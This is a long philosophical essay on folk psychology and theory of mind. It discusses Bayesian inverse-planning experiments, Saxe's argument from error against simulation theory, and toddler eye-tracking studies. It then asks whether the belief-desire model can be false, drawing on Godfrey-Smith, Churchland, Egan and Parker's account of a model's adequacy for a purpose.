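When the model leaves out the effort of walking, it no longer predicts people's judgments about the student's beliefs well. If a detour takes no effort, his walk round the building is no sign that he hoped to find something better there. People's judgments about beliefs therefore seem to depend on what they assume about effort and desire, as we would expect if people use a model whose parts are connected.

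The movement-cue model predicted people's ratings of beliefs as well as the full model did, which is awkward for Baker and colleagues. They reply that most of the cue model's predictions fell into two clusters and missed the finer differences in people's ratings. They also had to fit its weights separately for each experiment, ten in the first and 48 in the second, whereas the full model uses the same account of the agent in both. The second reply is stronger, since people who are skilled with a model should be able to apply it to new kinds of questions. A machine-learned predictor trained on enough human ratings might match those ratings too, but people answered the questions about the carts after only a few practice examples.

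The correlation of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it reflects differences between only seven types of animation, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far space and coming back. Within each type, the model's predictions for individual animations, of which there were 73 in all, were unrelated to people's ratings of desire, but those ratings hardly varied, so there was little left to predict.

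Baker and colleagues also showed five other animations but left them out of the analysis because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent. These would have been a good test of how far observers assume rationality. The experiments also did not include the kinds of action that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers (2025) thinks the belief-desire model handles badly, such as habits, fast skilled performances and many emotional reactions. A student who walks to the Korean truck every Tuesday without thinking may not prefer it to anything, and it would be useful to know what observers would infer about him.

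### Saxe's argument from error

A simulation theorist can accept nearly all of these results. The observer needs to know how likely somebody with a given belief and desire is to take a given path, and he can find out by planning a path himself. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), which applies the method to computers, describes it as an observer inverting the process by which he plans his own actions. But running a model in one's head is not always simulation in the simulation theorist's sense. Herschbach argues that only some of the "internal models" in control-theoretic accounts of the mind work by replicating another process. If the observer had a planner that he used only for thinking about other people, he would not be using his own decision-making to understand them.

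People's mistakes provide a better test. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, begins with an inner tube that shoots out of a spiral waterslide just above a pool. Many people draw it continuing along a curve, as though it kept some of the slide's bend. Someone who predicted the path with a toy tube and a scale-model slide would also make mistakes, but they would scatter around the right answer. Errors that all go in one direction are a sign of a mistaken theory. According to the simulation theory, interpreters use their own minds as the scale model, so Saxe looks for systematic errors about other people that do not match how the interpreters' own minds work.

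One of Saxe's examples is an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Somebody moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, keeping it hidden. The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult does not. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, nearly all four-year-olds say red. A child who imagined being in the adult's place should say that the adult doesn't know, or say green if she forgot to set her own knowledge aside. Saxe suggests that the children rely on the mistaken generalization that somebody who doesn't know something will get it wrong.

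Adults make systematic mistakes too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but each expected the other to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Undergraduates who had never met the couples expected the spouses to be even more biased in this way. More often, people expect others to be more sensible than they are. Saxe argues that Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and Solomon Asch's on conformity became famous because the participants did not behave as we confidently expect people to.

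The usual defence of simulation is that the interpreter's mind works properly but starts from the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this explanation for one common error, in which people credit others with their own private knowledge. It might also explain why people are surprised by Milgram's results, since readers do not have a man in a lab coat telling them to continue. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* offers simulation-based explanations of several cases in which adults expect too much or too little rationality, and of children's errors in false-belief tests. In a typical test, Maxi's chocolate is moved while he is out, and young children say he will look where it is now. That error at least matches what the children know. The bead task is harder for simulation to explain, because it is not obvious which wrong input would lead a child who knows that the bead is green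 to answer "red".

Nichols and Stich, who first used the argument against simulation, later gave up part of it. They noticed that people predict some things well, such as which inductive inferences others will draw, and concluded that accurate interpretation probably relies on simulation and inaccurate interpretation does not. Saxe replies that a theory with shortcuts will also give the right answer most of the time, because otherwise people would stop using the shortcuts. This seems right, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which method somebody used.

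Saxe's argument succeeds against pure simulation, which is all she claims. She allows that people may use a theory of mind to set up a simulation and correct its results, a position close to Godfrey-Smith's mixed view. But her evidence doesn't favor models over laws. "Ignorance means you get it wrong" is a short generalization about everyone, much like the laws Churchland had in mind. The experiment gives no reason to say instead, as Maibom could, that the child has a model of an ignorant person who makes mistakes.

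The errors also suggest that an interpreter can use an idealized model without realizing that it is idealized, which would make everyday interpretation less like science than Godfrey-Smith's comparison implies. Baker and colleagues suggest that people find violations of rationality surprising because their intuitive theories of mind are "rational to the core". Unlike a physicist who treats a string as weightless, people shocked by Milgram's results did not know that they were idealizing. They had assumed that the model's output matched real behaviour, so their mistake was in how they construed the model, even if they had never thought about that construal.

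### When children acquire the model

Baker and colleagues tested only adults and leave open when children can first make such inferences. Saxe reports that two-year-olds can reason correctly about somebody whose desires differ from their own, but that children need at least another year to do the same with beliefs. This is a problem for simulation, because children have had both beliefs and desires all along. This delay would make sense if they had a model of other people that included desires first and beliefs later.

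Other researchers thought that children could track beliefs much earlier. In an influential 2007 study, Victoria Southgate and colleagues measured where two-year-olds looked just before a person with a false belief acted, and the children seemed to expect her to act on that belief. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 160 children and help from two of the original researchers. Even when children could predict the person's action without thinking about a false belief, only about half looked towards the place where she was about to act. The test may therefore not measure children's expectations at all.

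In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tried again with new animations and an easier question: whether people distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. They tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The full report, reprinted in Lucie Zimmer's 2025 thesis, describes a bear chasing a mouse through a tunnel with two exits, each leading to a box. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches this or is away and returns afterwards. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer watches.

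Adults looked at the exit near the mouse about 58 per cent of the time when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38 per cent when it did not. These percentages come from the fitted statistical model and leave out looks elsewhere on the screen. Nobody had asked the adults to think about what the bear knew. When the bear did not know, they favoured the wrong exit, which is odd because a bear that doesn't know where the mouse is should be equally likely to try either one. They may have made the same mistake as the four-year-olds with the beads, or assumed that the bear would try the mouse's first hiding place.

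The toddlers also tended to look towards the mouse, but more when the bear was ignorant (about 66 per cent) than when it knew (about 56 per cent). If they were tracking the bear's knowledge, they should have done the opposite. Older toddlers did not show the expected pattern any more clearly than younger ones. Schuwerk and colleagues do not conclude that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. The two versions differed slightly in timing, and the one with the knowing bear required viewers to follow both animals at once. Adults glanced back and forth between the animals much more often than toddlers, who mostly watched the mouse.

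The study therefore does little to show when children start using the model. In the practice trials, toddlers did look ahead to where the bear was going, which suggests they expected it to pursue its goal. The test did not include false beliefs, so even the expected result could not have shown when children begin to understand them.

Two other projects from 2025 suggest that parts of the model may develop early. Zimmer and colleagues showed toddlers two characters, one who "knows" that an object is in one box and one who "thinks" it is in the other. At 27 and 36 months, the toddlers looked more at the first character's box, but their preference reversed after a narrator asked where the object was, and nobody is sure why. Varga proposes that infants who cannot yet speak may expect people to look for information that serves their goals, to be drawn to new things and to search efficiently. An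 infant could have these expectations without understanding that people can be wrong.

### Slors's warning

Marc Slors (2012) accepts that people use models of beliefs and desires, but he thinks they are mistaken about when they use them. In his view, people mostly respond to one another without attributing mental states, even though they feel that they are reading minds all the time. They talk about beliefs and desires afterwards to explain why they understood somebody's behaviour as they did. This talk is a model of the earlier process, and people mistake it for the process itself.

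For example, a passenger moves her bag when a man with a pushchair comes towards the bus doors. If a friend asks why, she says she could see he wanted to get off. Her explanation uses a belief-desire model, but she may only have reacted to the pushchair when she moved the bag. A psychologist whose Bayesian model predicted when passengers move their bags could commit the model-model fallacy about her. Slors says his argument does not depend on whether people's theory of mind consists of laws or of models like Maibom's.

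Slors can accept much of the evidence, because it comes from answers to questions and he never denied that people interpret others when they stop to do it. In the first food-truck experiment, participants rated the student's beliefs and desires because the experimenters asked them to, after they had seen where he went. The spouses were also answering a question. The second food-truck experiment is harder for him to explain, because the experimenters asked only about the carts. Still, the participants had a list of the man's preferences and time to think, so their task was more like a puzzle than an everyday encounter.

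The adults who watched the bear come closest to using the model unprompted, since nobody questioned them and they had only four seconds. But they may not have attributed a belief or even knowledge. Butterfill (2022), in *The Myth of Mindreading*, points out that a person can track what others perceive with a model that contains only lines of sight. An adult could have looked at the right exit just by noticing that the bear was out of view when the mouse moved. Butterfill also reports that a wide range of theory-of-mind tasks does not appear to measure one underlying ability, so success with the food trucks is weak evidence about how people follow the bear.

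### Is this a claim about psychological mechanism?

Baker and colleagues describe their proposal as a "computational-level claim", meaning that it concerns which problem people solve and what answer they reach, not the steps they take. The neighbour's table covers every combination of belief and desire at once, but an observer could instead guess what the student wants from where the student ends up, then work out what the student must have expected. Baker and colleagues' model is a scientific model whose target is the observer, and they use it with a fairly weak construal. They expect its output to match people's judgments but leave open how closely its inner workings match people's thinking. Inferring from the correlations that people carry out Bayesian calculations in their heads would be the kind of mistake Tom made about the beetles.

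Butterfill separates the question of which model characterizes a process from the question of what links the model to the process. Sometimes the interpreter represents the model. In other cases the model is only implicit in the limits on how the process works, and the equations are a theorist's tool that the interpreter doesn't know about. The claim that people use models could mean either.

Godfrey-Smith and Maibom's account requires more than an implicit model, because they say people can set up an imagined agent, change it and see what follows. Petra's two colleagues did this aloud, so their conversation is direct evidence that they used a model, and no discovery about their brains would show that they hadn't. The model view is therefore a psychological claim that could be false, but for cases like this it does not depend on any particular mechanism.

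The claim is stronger if it also covers people who are not discussing anybody, such as the driver who brakes because the man ahead seems to want to turn left. She may have pictured what he wants, or she may just have learned that cars that slow down near a junction often turn. Experiments have not yet shown which. Researchers could investigate this in a driving simulator by telling some drivers that the man ahead wrongly believes the left turn is closed. If those drivers brake later than others when his car slows down in exactly the same way, they are responding to more than the car's movement.

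## Whether a model can be false

Suppose that the driving-simulator test and others like it come out well for the model view, and psychologists agree that people interpret one another with a belief-desire model. Godfrey-Smith thinks that eliminativists would then have nothing to call false. With the steps spelled out, his argument is this:

1. Only something that makes claims about the world can be false.
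2. A model on its own makes no claims about the world.
3. Folk psychology is a model.
4. So folk psychology cannot be false.

If this argument is sound, the eliminativist's premise that folk psychology is radically false cannot be right, because folk psychology consists of models, and a model, like a bicycle, is not the kind of thing that can be false.

By the same reasoning, folk psychology cannot be true, which conflicts with some defenses of it. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a certain computational relation to a sentence in an inner code. Egan writes that finding such a code would vindicate folk psychology. On Godfrey-Smith's view, it would vindicate only the people who had used the model to make strong claims about what is in the head.

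Stich and Ravenscroft had considered a similar argument about instructions. Fodor imagined a little man in the head who looks up a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows its instructions. Such a book can work well or badly, but it isn't true or false. If people's skill at interpreting others came entirely from such a book, nobody could refute the book. But Stich and Ravenscroft add that instructions can presuppose something false. An eighteenth-century manual might have included an instruction to heat ore until it had absorbed enough phlogiston. The instruction isn't a claim, but it still fails if there is no phlogiston.

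A model is safer than a manual in this respect. A physicist who imagines a weightless string does not presuppose that such strings exist, and someone who imagines an agent with beliefs need not presuppose that real people have beliefs. But anyone who asks which beliefs a particular real person has does presuppose this.

The argument also works only if "folk psychology" means the same thing in it as in the eliminativist's premise. Godfrey-Smith says we needn't be distracted by whether the term covers just the core model, the core model with its usual construals, or a larger family of models. That is fair for most of his purposes, but the difference matters here because anyone who uses a model under a construal is making claims. If folk psychology includes the usual construals, it is more than a model, and step 3 is wrong. Godfrey-Smith can avoid this by reserving the term for the bare model,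 but eliminativists can then say that they were talking about the rest.

### Eliminativism as a thesis about construals

The claim that a model maps the inner causes of action is a claim about people, and it could be false. Eliminativists can therefore restate their thesis as the claim that when people use the belief-desire model to describe what is going on inside somebody, their descriptions are radically false.

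On a strong construal of Inspector Clouseau's profile, he has separate inner states for his beliefs about the hotel and the train, and there is a fact about which of them made him suspect the butler. If human memory works like the neural network that Ramsey and colleagues built, he has no such states and the strong construal is false. But someone who used the profile only to predict that Clouseau would accuse the butler has made no mistake.

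The network is also a model, and Godfrey-Smith points out that a model in cognitive science has no definite commitments until somebody adds a hypothesis to it. So the restated argument compares two hypotheses about Clouseau. One is that his memory is like the network in how it stores information, and the other is that it is like the belief-desire model in having a separate state for each belief. Eliminativists need evidence for the first hypothesis, and a toy network does not provide it.

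Some strong construals are false whatever neuroscientists discover. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that he unplugged the phone. Egan observes that he must also have lost the beliefs that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. A construal that treats every belief as a separate item that can disappear by itself is therefore wrong about Henry. A more careful user could keep the model unchanged and say that beliefs come and go in clusters.

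A user whose construal fails can always fall back on a weaker one, which may look like a way of never admitting defeat, but she loses something each time. If she retreats from "his belief about the train made him suspicious" to "he acts as a suspicious man would", she can still predict what Clouseau will do but can no longer explain why.

Godfrey-Smith can accept all of this. He aimed to dissolve the debate about eliminativism, but the single question of whether folk psychology is true has instead been replaced by separate questions about which construals people use and whether each is right.

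The restated thesis is also weaker than the original, because it doesn't imply that there are no beliefs. To reach that conclusion, eliminativists would have to add that nothing counts as a belief unless it fits the strong construal. Churchland had a reason to say something like this, since he thought that the laws of folk psychology fix what "belief" means. But if people have a model with many construals rather than a set of laws, an eliminativist has to explain why the strong construal should fix the meaning rather than another.

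### If every theory is a family of models

If the semantic view is right, the theory of phlogiston was also a family of models. Anyone who holds this view and also wants to use the argument from neutrality faces an awkward choice. If a theory consists only of models, then no theory has ever been false, and the chemists who gave up phlogiston were not correcting an error in it. If a theory also includes hypotheses about what its models fit, then the phlogiston theory was false because its hypotheses were. But folk psychology would then include hypotheses too, and it could be false in the same way.

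Godfrey-Smith avoids the choice by rejecting the semantic view, so he can allow that some theories make claims directly about the world. A chemist who said that a burning candle gives off phlogiston, for example, was making a claim about the candle itself. Godfrey-Smith therefore needs a reason to count folk psychology as modelling, and his reason is that people use the same profile for such different purposes.

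Maibom's position is harder to combine with the argument. In her doctoral thesis, Maibom (2000) argued that "theory" in "theory-theory" should mean what it means in "scientific theory". She later came to see theories as made of models instead of laws, but she still compared folk psychology with scientific theories in general. If folk psychology is a theory in the scientific sense, it can turn out false in the same sense as scientific theories can.

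She could give up the argument from neutrality and lose little, because her aim was to explain how people can know folk psychology without knowing laws. In fact she seems to need folk psychology to be capable of truth, since nobody can know something that isn't true. If people know things about one another by combining models with hypotheses, some of those hypotheses must be true, and a hypothesis about what a real woman wants could have been false.

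A related worry does not depend on the semantic view. Stich and Ravenscroft accept that a mental model might be neither true nor false, but only if there is no single, well-motivated way of translating it into sentences. A bus map translates easily into a list of the stops on each route, and it can be wrong. The belief-desire model also seems at least partly translatable, for example into the sentence "An agent who expects rain and wants to stay dry will fetch an umbrella."

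But that sentence describes the imagined agent, and it is true because the interpreter imagined the agent that way. A bus company prints its map to tell passengers where the buses go. If somebody drew the same map for an invented city, it would translate into the same kind of list, but there would be no real buses for it to be wrong about. So whether a model can be true or false depends on whether people use it to tell one another something about a real target, not on whether it can be translated.

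### Asserting ascriptions and general truths

People often use folk psychology to say what someone thinks or feels. If one neighbour remarks that the woman at the gate thinks it is going to rain, another can say "No, she doesn't", and they may argue about it. A jury may have to decide whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired, and he may go to prison if they decide he did not. Even if the model itself contains no claims, these people seem to be making them, and an eliminativist can say that every one of their claims is false.

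Churchland's account of how we know about other minds supports this objection. He argues that a man who judges that the woman next door has thoughts and wishes is adopting "a singular explanatory hypothesis" about her, not generalizing from his own case. The hypothesis is credible if it explains and predicts what she does better than its competitors. Churchland thinks the man needs the laws of folk psychology as background. Godfrey-Smith's account replaces those laws with a model, but it is hard to see why that would stop the man's hypothesis from being about her.

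Godfrey-Smith replies that many everyday ascriptions have no definite truth conditions. This covers much casual talk, but not the jury case. When an ascription is definite because the speaker has adopted a strong construal, Godfrey-Smith has to accept that it can be false, and the eliminativist is again attacking a construal.

The strength of the construal a court needs depends on the case. Egan imagines somebody who kills while a hypnotist controls him. If a court could establish this, and he had not paid the hypnotist to do it, the court would not convict him of murder, because his own beliefs and desires did not cause the killing. The court can reach that verdict without knowing how his brain stores beliefs.

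Suppose a defendant both feared for his life and hated the man he shot, and the law excuses him only if he fired out of fear. The court has to decide which of the two states led him to fire, which is the same kind of question as whether the hotel or the train made Clouseau suspicious. If eliminativists could show that minds contain no separate states of this kind, they would have shown that some verdicts depend on questions without answers, and the model's neutrality would not help the court.

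People also accept general statements about minds. Stich and Ravenscroft expect their readers to agree that somebody who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and then comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. They expect the same agreement that somebody at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. On one reading, folk psychology is a collection of such platitudes, or a tidy theory that entails them. They call this reading "external" because the platitudes or theory need not be in people's heads when they interpret others.

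On that reading, folk psychology makes claims regardless of how people interpret one another. Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that eliminativism would collapse if people interpret one another by simulation, since there would be no theory left to be false. Ian Ravenscroft and others later persuaded Stich that this was too hasty, because people who simulate still agree about the scorpion. People who use models also agree about it.

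A defender of the model view can say that some platitudes describe the imagined agent. That is plausible when a platitude sounds like a textbook exercise, as the one about the scorpion does, but someone who accepts the one about beer presumably has real bars in mind. Stich and Ravenscroft themselves doubt that eliminativists would gain much by refuting folk psychology on the external reading. There may be several equally simple ways to organize the platitudes into a theory, and the one an eliminativist refutes may have little to do with how people predict one another.

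Calling the platitudes false raises a further problem. Churchland writes his laws in a logical notation in which "anyone who fears that p desires that not-p" is false only if somebody fears that p and does not desire that not-p. If nobody had fears, there would be no exceptions, so the law would not be false. An eliminativist who thinks there are no propositional attitudes at all therefore cannot mean that the laws, written this way, are false. The error must lie in the additional claim that real people have such states. On Godfrey-Smith's view, that claim is not part of the model, and people make it only when they apply the model to somebody under a fairly strong construal.

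### Churchland's alchemist

Churchland anticipated a defence of this sort in 1981, when he criticised functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. To show what is wrong with this defence of folk psychology, he imagined somebody defending alchemy the same way.

Some alchemists explained the properties of matter by four spirits, which they called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury explained why metals shine and melt. Once Lavoisier and Dalton had developed modern chemistry, chemists no longer needed the spirits. But if alchemy had lasted a little longer, an ingenious alchemist might have claimed that containing the spirit of mercury was really a functional state. On this account, a lump of matter is in that state if it reflects light, melts when heated and combines with other matter in the same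 state, whatever atoms it contains. Alchemy would then describe a level of organization that atomic chemistry could not replace, and alchemists could even say that they knew how to make gold, in a suitably weak sense of "gold".

Churchland calls this strategy "a smokescreen for the preservation of error and confusion". He thinks one could use it to rescue phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine, and that it would have protected any inner states that folklore had attributed to us, however crazy.

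The argument from neutrality seems open to the same objection. If "alchemy" or "witchcraft" replaces "folk psychology" in step 3, the conclusion is that alchemy or witchcraft cannot be false. For example, an inquisitor can imagine a village in which a woman with a grudge casts a spell and her neighbour's cow dies, without claiming anything about real cows.

Godfrey-Smith could reply that alchemists and inquisitors were not modelling, so step 3 is wrong in their case. But this would be hard to establish for all of them. Churchland himself remarks that the alchemists' theory followed their practice more than it guided it, and that their control over their materials, such as it was, came mostly from skills they had learned as apprentices. Some of them may have held the theory loosely.

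The better reply is to accept that an imaginary village with witches in it is not false, since accepting this has no bad consequences. But inquisitors declared that particular women had done harm by magic, and women died because of it. Those declarations were false, even though the model is not. Churchland's alchemist redefines "mercury" so that what alchemists have always said comes out true. The model view does not make anyone's past assertions true in this way, whether they were about spirits or about beliefs.

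It also avoids another fault that Churchland finds in functionalism. Functionalists compare the mind to a mousetrap or a calculator, which people build to a specification. If a mousetrap does not fit its specification, we blame the mousetrap. Churchland objects that in psychology the description has to fit the people it describes. When the beetles on an island do not behave like the one-locus model, nothing is wrong with the beetles, and the model's imaginary population is unchanged. The biologist was wrong to say that the two were alike, and Churchland would want the blame to fall there.

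But this reply greatly weakens the argument from neutrality. If the argument applies equally to beliefs and to the spirit of mercury, it gives us no reason to take beliefs more seriously than spirits. Defenders of folk psychology who think beliefs are in better standing have to check how many of the claims people make with each model are true. Churchland could agree with that, but he would expect many of the claims about beliefs to be false.

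### Egan's theory with very few commitments

Egan defends folk psychology as a theory of inner causes that leaves open how the brain realises them. In her view, people tacitly know its laws. One such law is that, other things being equal, someone who fears a thing does not want it.

Part of her evidence is the way people talk. "Because" seems to mean the same in "He took an umbrella because he expected rain" as in "The roof leaked because a tile slipped", so people apparently do regard beliefs as causes. She uses developmental psychology to support the claim that they assume little more than this. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by the age of six or seven, and she finds no evidence that they have any opinion about how the mind stores beliefs. Adults agree remarkably well about who believes what, although they disagree about what a belief is or have never considered it. Some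 might think it is a state of an immaterial soul.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Egan's view with other "light-duty" accounts, including fictionalist ones. This understates the view's commitments, because Egan insists that beliefs are real causes and that folk psychology could therefore be false. She describes a robot that behaves exactly like a human being while Martian scientists control its limbs and speech remotely. An observer could predict the robot's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But no beliefs or desires of its own cause that behavior, and it may not have any. If most people were robots of this kind, folk psychology would be false. Egan thinks only something about as fantastic as this would clearly show that folk psychology is false.

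Her theory falls between two of the construals that the model view allows, as the case of Clouseau shows:

| Position | Claim about Clouseau | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Weak construal | He will accuse the butler | He lets the butler go |
| Egan's theory | His own beliefs led him to accuse the butler, however his brain stores them | Martians were working his speech |
| Strong construal | He stores his beliefs about the hotel and the train separately, and one or both of them led him to accuse the butler | His memory works like the neural network |

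The model view has little advantage over Egan's if the only aim is to answer the neural-network argument. On either view, neuroscientists are unlikely to refute folk psychology, and Egan's does not depend on any account of what models are. She can also say that folk psychology is true, which Godfrey-Smith cannot.

The model view accounts better for the different ways people use folk psychology. On Egan's theory, every ascription makes a claim about inner causes. Suppose a driver decides that the man ahead wants to turn left, and brakes in time, but the man is one of the Martians' robots. Egan must count the driver's judgement as false, although the driver was right about everything he cared about. Godfrey-Smith can say that the driver used the model to make a correct prediction, and that a psychologist who used the same profile to explain why the robot turned would be wrong. Egan could answer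 that the driver said something false that happened to serve his purpose, as people do when they round off the time. Still, it seems more natural to say that the driver had no view about the causes.

Egan also needs her laws to be true of real people, other things being equal. Somebody queuing for a roller coaster may both fear the first drop and want it very much. Egan must say that other things are not equal here, whereas Godfrey-Smith can say that the interpreter's simple agent matches this person poorly and that a better version of the model would give the agent more complicated feelings.

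The two views also differ about philosophers who expect more of the mind than ordinary people do. Martin Davies argued that, on our ordinary conception of a thinker, somebody who has the concept of coffee must have a single inner state that is active whenever she reasons about coffee. In some neural networks, coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar produce similar patterns of activity with no part common to all of them. Davies concluded that if the best account of our minds is a network of this kind, we do not have beliefs. Egan replies that ordinary people have no opinion about whether a thinker needs such a single state. She suspects that philosophers picked up the requirement from the theory that the mind works like a conventional computer, which had dominated their subject for twenty years.

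She is probably right about ordinary people. But a cognitive scientist studying how people reason might have good grounds for asking whether there is a single state for coffee, and might use the belief-desire model to frame the question. Godfrey-Smith can treat Davies's requirement as a strong construal that suits the scientist's purpose but would be out of place on the road. If that construal turns out to be wrong, the scientist has learned something about reasoning, and nobody has to conclude that there are no believers.

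### Reaching the conclusion without the premise about falsity

If the term "folk psychology" refers only to a model, no discovery can show that folk psychology is false. Anyone arguing against it from neuroscience has to name a construal of the model, show that people rely on that construal, and show that it is wrong about them. The argument from neutrality establishes this if Godfrey-Smith is right about how people interpret one another.

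An eliminativist could accept every step of the argument and still deny that beliefs exist. A physicist's model of a pendulum can include a weightless string although no such string exists, and beliefs might be like that string.

She would need a different argument for her conclusion, and Stich and Ravenscroft mention one. Some eliminativists seem to argue from the claim that a mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs. Somebody could predict this from the way neuroscience is developing, without calling folk psychology false, and then infer that there are no beliefs. Stich and Ravenscroft say that explicit arguments for this inference are hard to find. It needs one, because quantum physics, as Egan points out, has not vindicated our ordinary talk of tables and chairs, and that does not mean there are none.

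## How models are given up, and whether this one could be

Suppose neuroscientists one day complete their account of the brain, and it never mentions beliefs. The neighbour could still say that the woman at the gate thinks it is going to rain. An eliminativist who wants to discard folk psychology could therefore be asking for any of three things: that people stop using the belief-desire model, that scientists stop using it while everyone else carries on, or that people deny that beliefs and desires exist, even if they keep talking about them. Churchland looked forward to all three, since he thought a finished neuroscience could change how people understand one another and even how they introspect.

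Giving up a model is different from denying that its elements exist. A commuter who swaps her paper map for a phone has given up the map without denying that its streets exist. A sailor can work out his position by imagining the stars fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, while being sure that there is no sphere. If models are neither true nor false, nobody can refute them, but people still give them up, often for good reasons.

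### Good enough for what?

Scientists usually know from the start that a model departs from the truth, so Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, sees little point in trying to confirm or falsify it as a whole. They can instead test whether it is adequate for a purpose. A model is adequate in one instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate in a type of use if using it on occasions of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose. A bad forecasting model that happens to give an accurate forecast is adequate only in that instance.

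A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water will pass a danger mark at certain places in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate if these forecasters, following their usual procedure with their computers working, will very likely get the answer right. A more accurate model can be less adequate, because its equations may be too complicated for users to find the explanation in them, or it may run too slowly. Planners comparing flood policies for the Rhine delta, for example, needed a model fast enough to test a great many policies.

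The driver who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left has about a second to judge and can see only his brake lights. A perfect simulation of the man's brain would be useless to her if it took an hour to run. Parker expects some reasons for preferring simpler models, including the limits of human cognition, to last even as computers get faster. In a later handbook chapter, Parker (2024) lists fitness for purpose as one of several ways to think about a model's quality, alongside accuracy and relevant similarity.

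Parker does not say when to retire a model, but her standard suggests an answer. If a model is only ever good or bad *for* something, a reason to keep it has to name a purpose that people still have, that the model serves, and that nothing else serves as well at a bearable cost. It makes sense to retire the model when no such purpose is left. Each purpose can drop out in one of two ways:

1. A rival serves it at least as well, at a cost people can bear.
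2. The purpose lapses, because people no longer want to do that thing.

The rival can differ from one purpose to the next, and it need not be a model. For example, someone who gives up horoscopes and stops forecasting her luck loses no accuracy. The burdens of switching include time, equipment, learning and whatever else people would have to change. The conditions concern good reasons for keeping or dropping a model, though people also keep models out of habit and drop them because of fashion. The conditions also take truth into account, since Parker allows that accurate description can itself be a purpose. A model that is wrong about how its target works fails at that purpose, however well it serves others.

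### A sky, an atom and a fluid

At noon, a navigator in the North Atlantic measures the sun's height above the southern horizon as 52 degrees. Her almanac lists the sun as 10 degrees north of the celestial equator, the circle in the sky directly above the Earth's equator. Her latitude is 90 − 52 + 10 = 48 degrees north. This calculation uses a model with the Earth at the centre. She could start from a sun-centred model, work out the Earth's position and tilt, and convert these into what she sees from the deck, but that would take more work and give the same latitude.

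Astronomers long ago dropped the Earth-centred sky as an account of how the planets move, but sailors can still use it to navigate by the stars. Satellite navigation could replace it there, since it gives a position in seconds. Navies still teach the older method because receivers fail and enemies can jam the signal.

Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, with an energy of −13.6/n² electronvolts in orbit number n. When the electron drops from the third orbit to the second, the atom should emit 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts, as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Hydrogen does emit light at that wavelength. Quantum mechanics gives the same energies without any orbits and also works for helium, where Bohr's model fails, so researchers no longer use the Bohr model. Teachers still use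 it because a sixteen-year-old can do Bohr's calculation in one lesson but can't solve Schrödinger's equation. As a result, some pupils leave school believing that the orbits are real.

Many scientists in the late eighteenth century thought that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and can't be created or destroyed. The model correctly predicted that a kilogram of water at 80 degrees mixed with a kilogram at 20 would end up at 50, because the two would share their caloric. But Count Rumford noticed while supervising the boring of cannon that friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues, whereas a fluid that can't be created should run out. By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists were turning to energy instead. The new theory used the same arithmetic for the mixed water, so they lost almost nothing for that purpose by switching.

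| Model | Still in use? | Science's own account? | Do its special elements exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-centred sky | Yes, for navigation | No | There is no sphere |
| Bohr atom | Yes, for teaching | No | Electrons exist, but they have no such orbits |
| Caloric | Hardly at all | No | There is no such fluid |

The last column is roughly the same for all three models, but people use two of them every day. People gave up caloric because a rival could do all its jobs and was easy to use. An eliminativist who wants people to stop talking about beliefs therefore has to do more than argue that there are none.

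### Hochstein's comparison with the nerve impulse

The philosopher Eric Hochstein expects the belief-desire model to survive inside science as well as outside it. Hochstein (2012), in *Minds, models and mechanisms*, argues that it is a phenomenological model, one that captures how a system behaves without describing the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He compares it with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which they based on measurements of a giant nerve fibre in the squid. One term gives the current that potassium carries across the cell's membrane:

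*current = g × n⁴ × (V − E)*

Here g is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which the current stops. The number n lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power because it fitted their measurements. They could predict the course of the impulse with their equations, but they insisted that they had not explained it. To explain it mechanistically, they would have had to say which parts are involved, how those parts are arranged, and how they interact.

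Hochstein thinks beliefs work in the same way. If we say that his dog barks at a shadow because it takes the shadow for an animal, we say something about what the dog would do in other circumstances, but nothing about its nerve cells. He counts this as a limited kind of explanation. A fuller one would show why the pattern holds and when it would fail.

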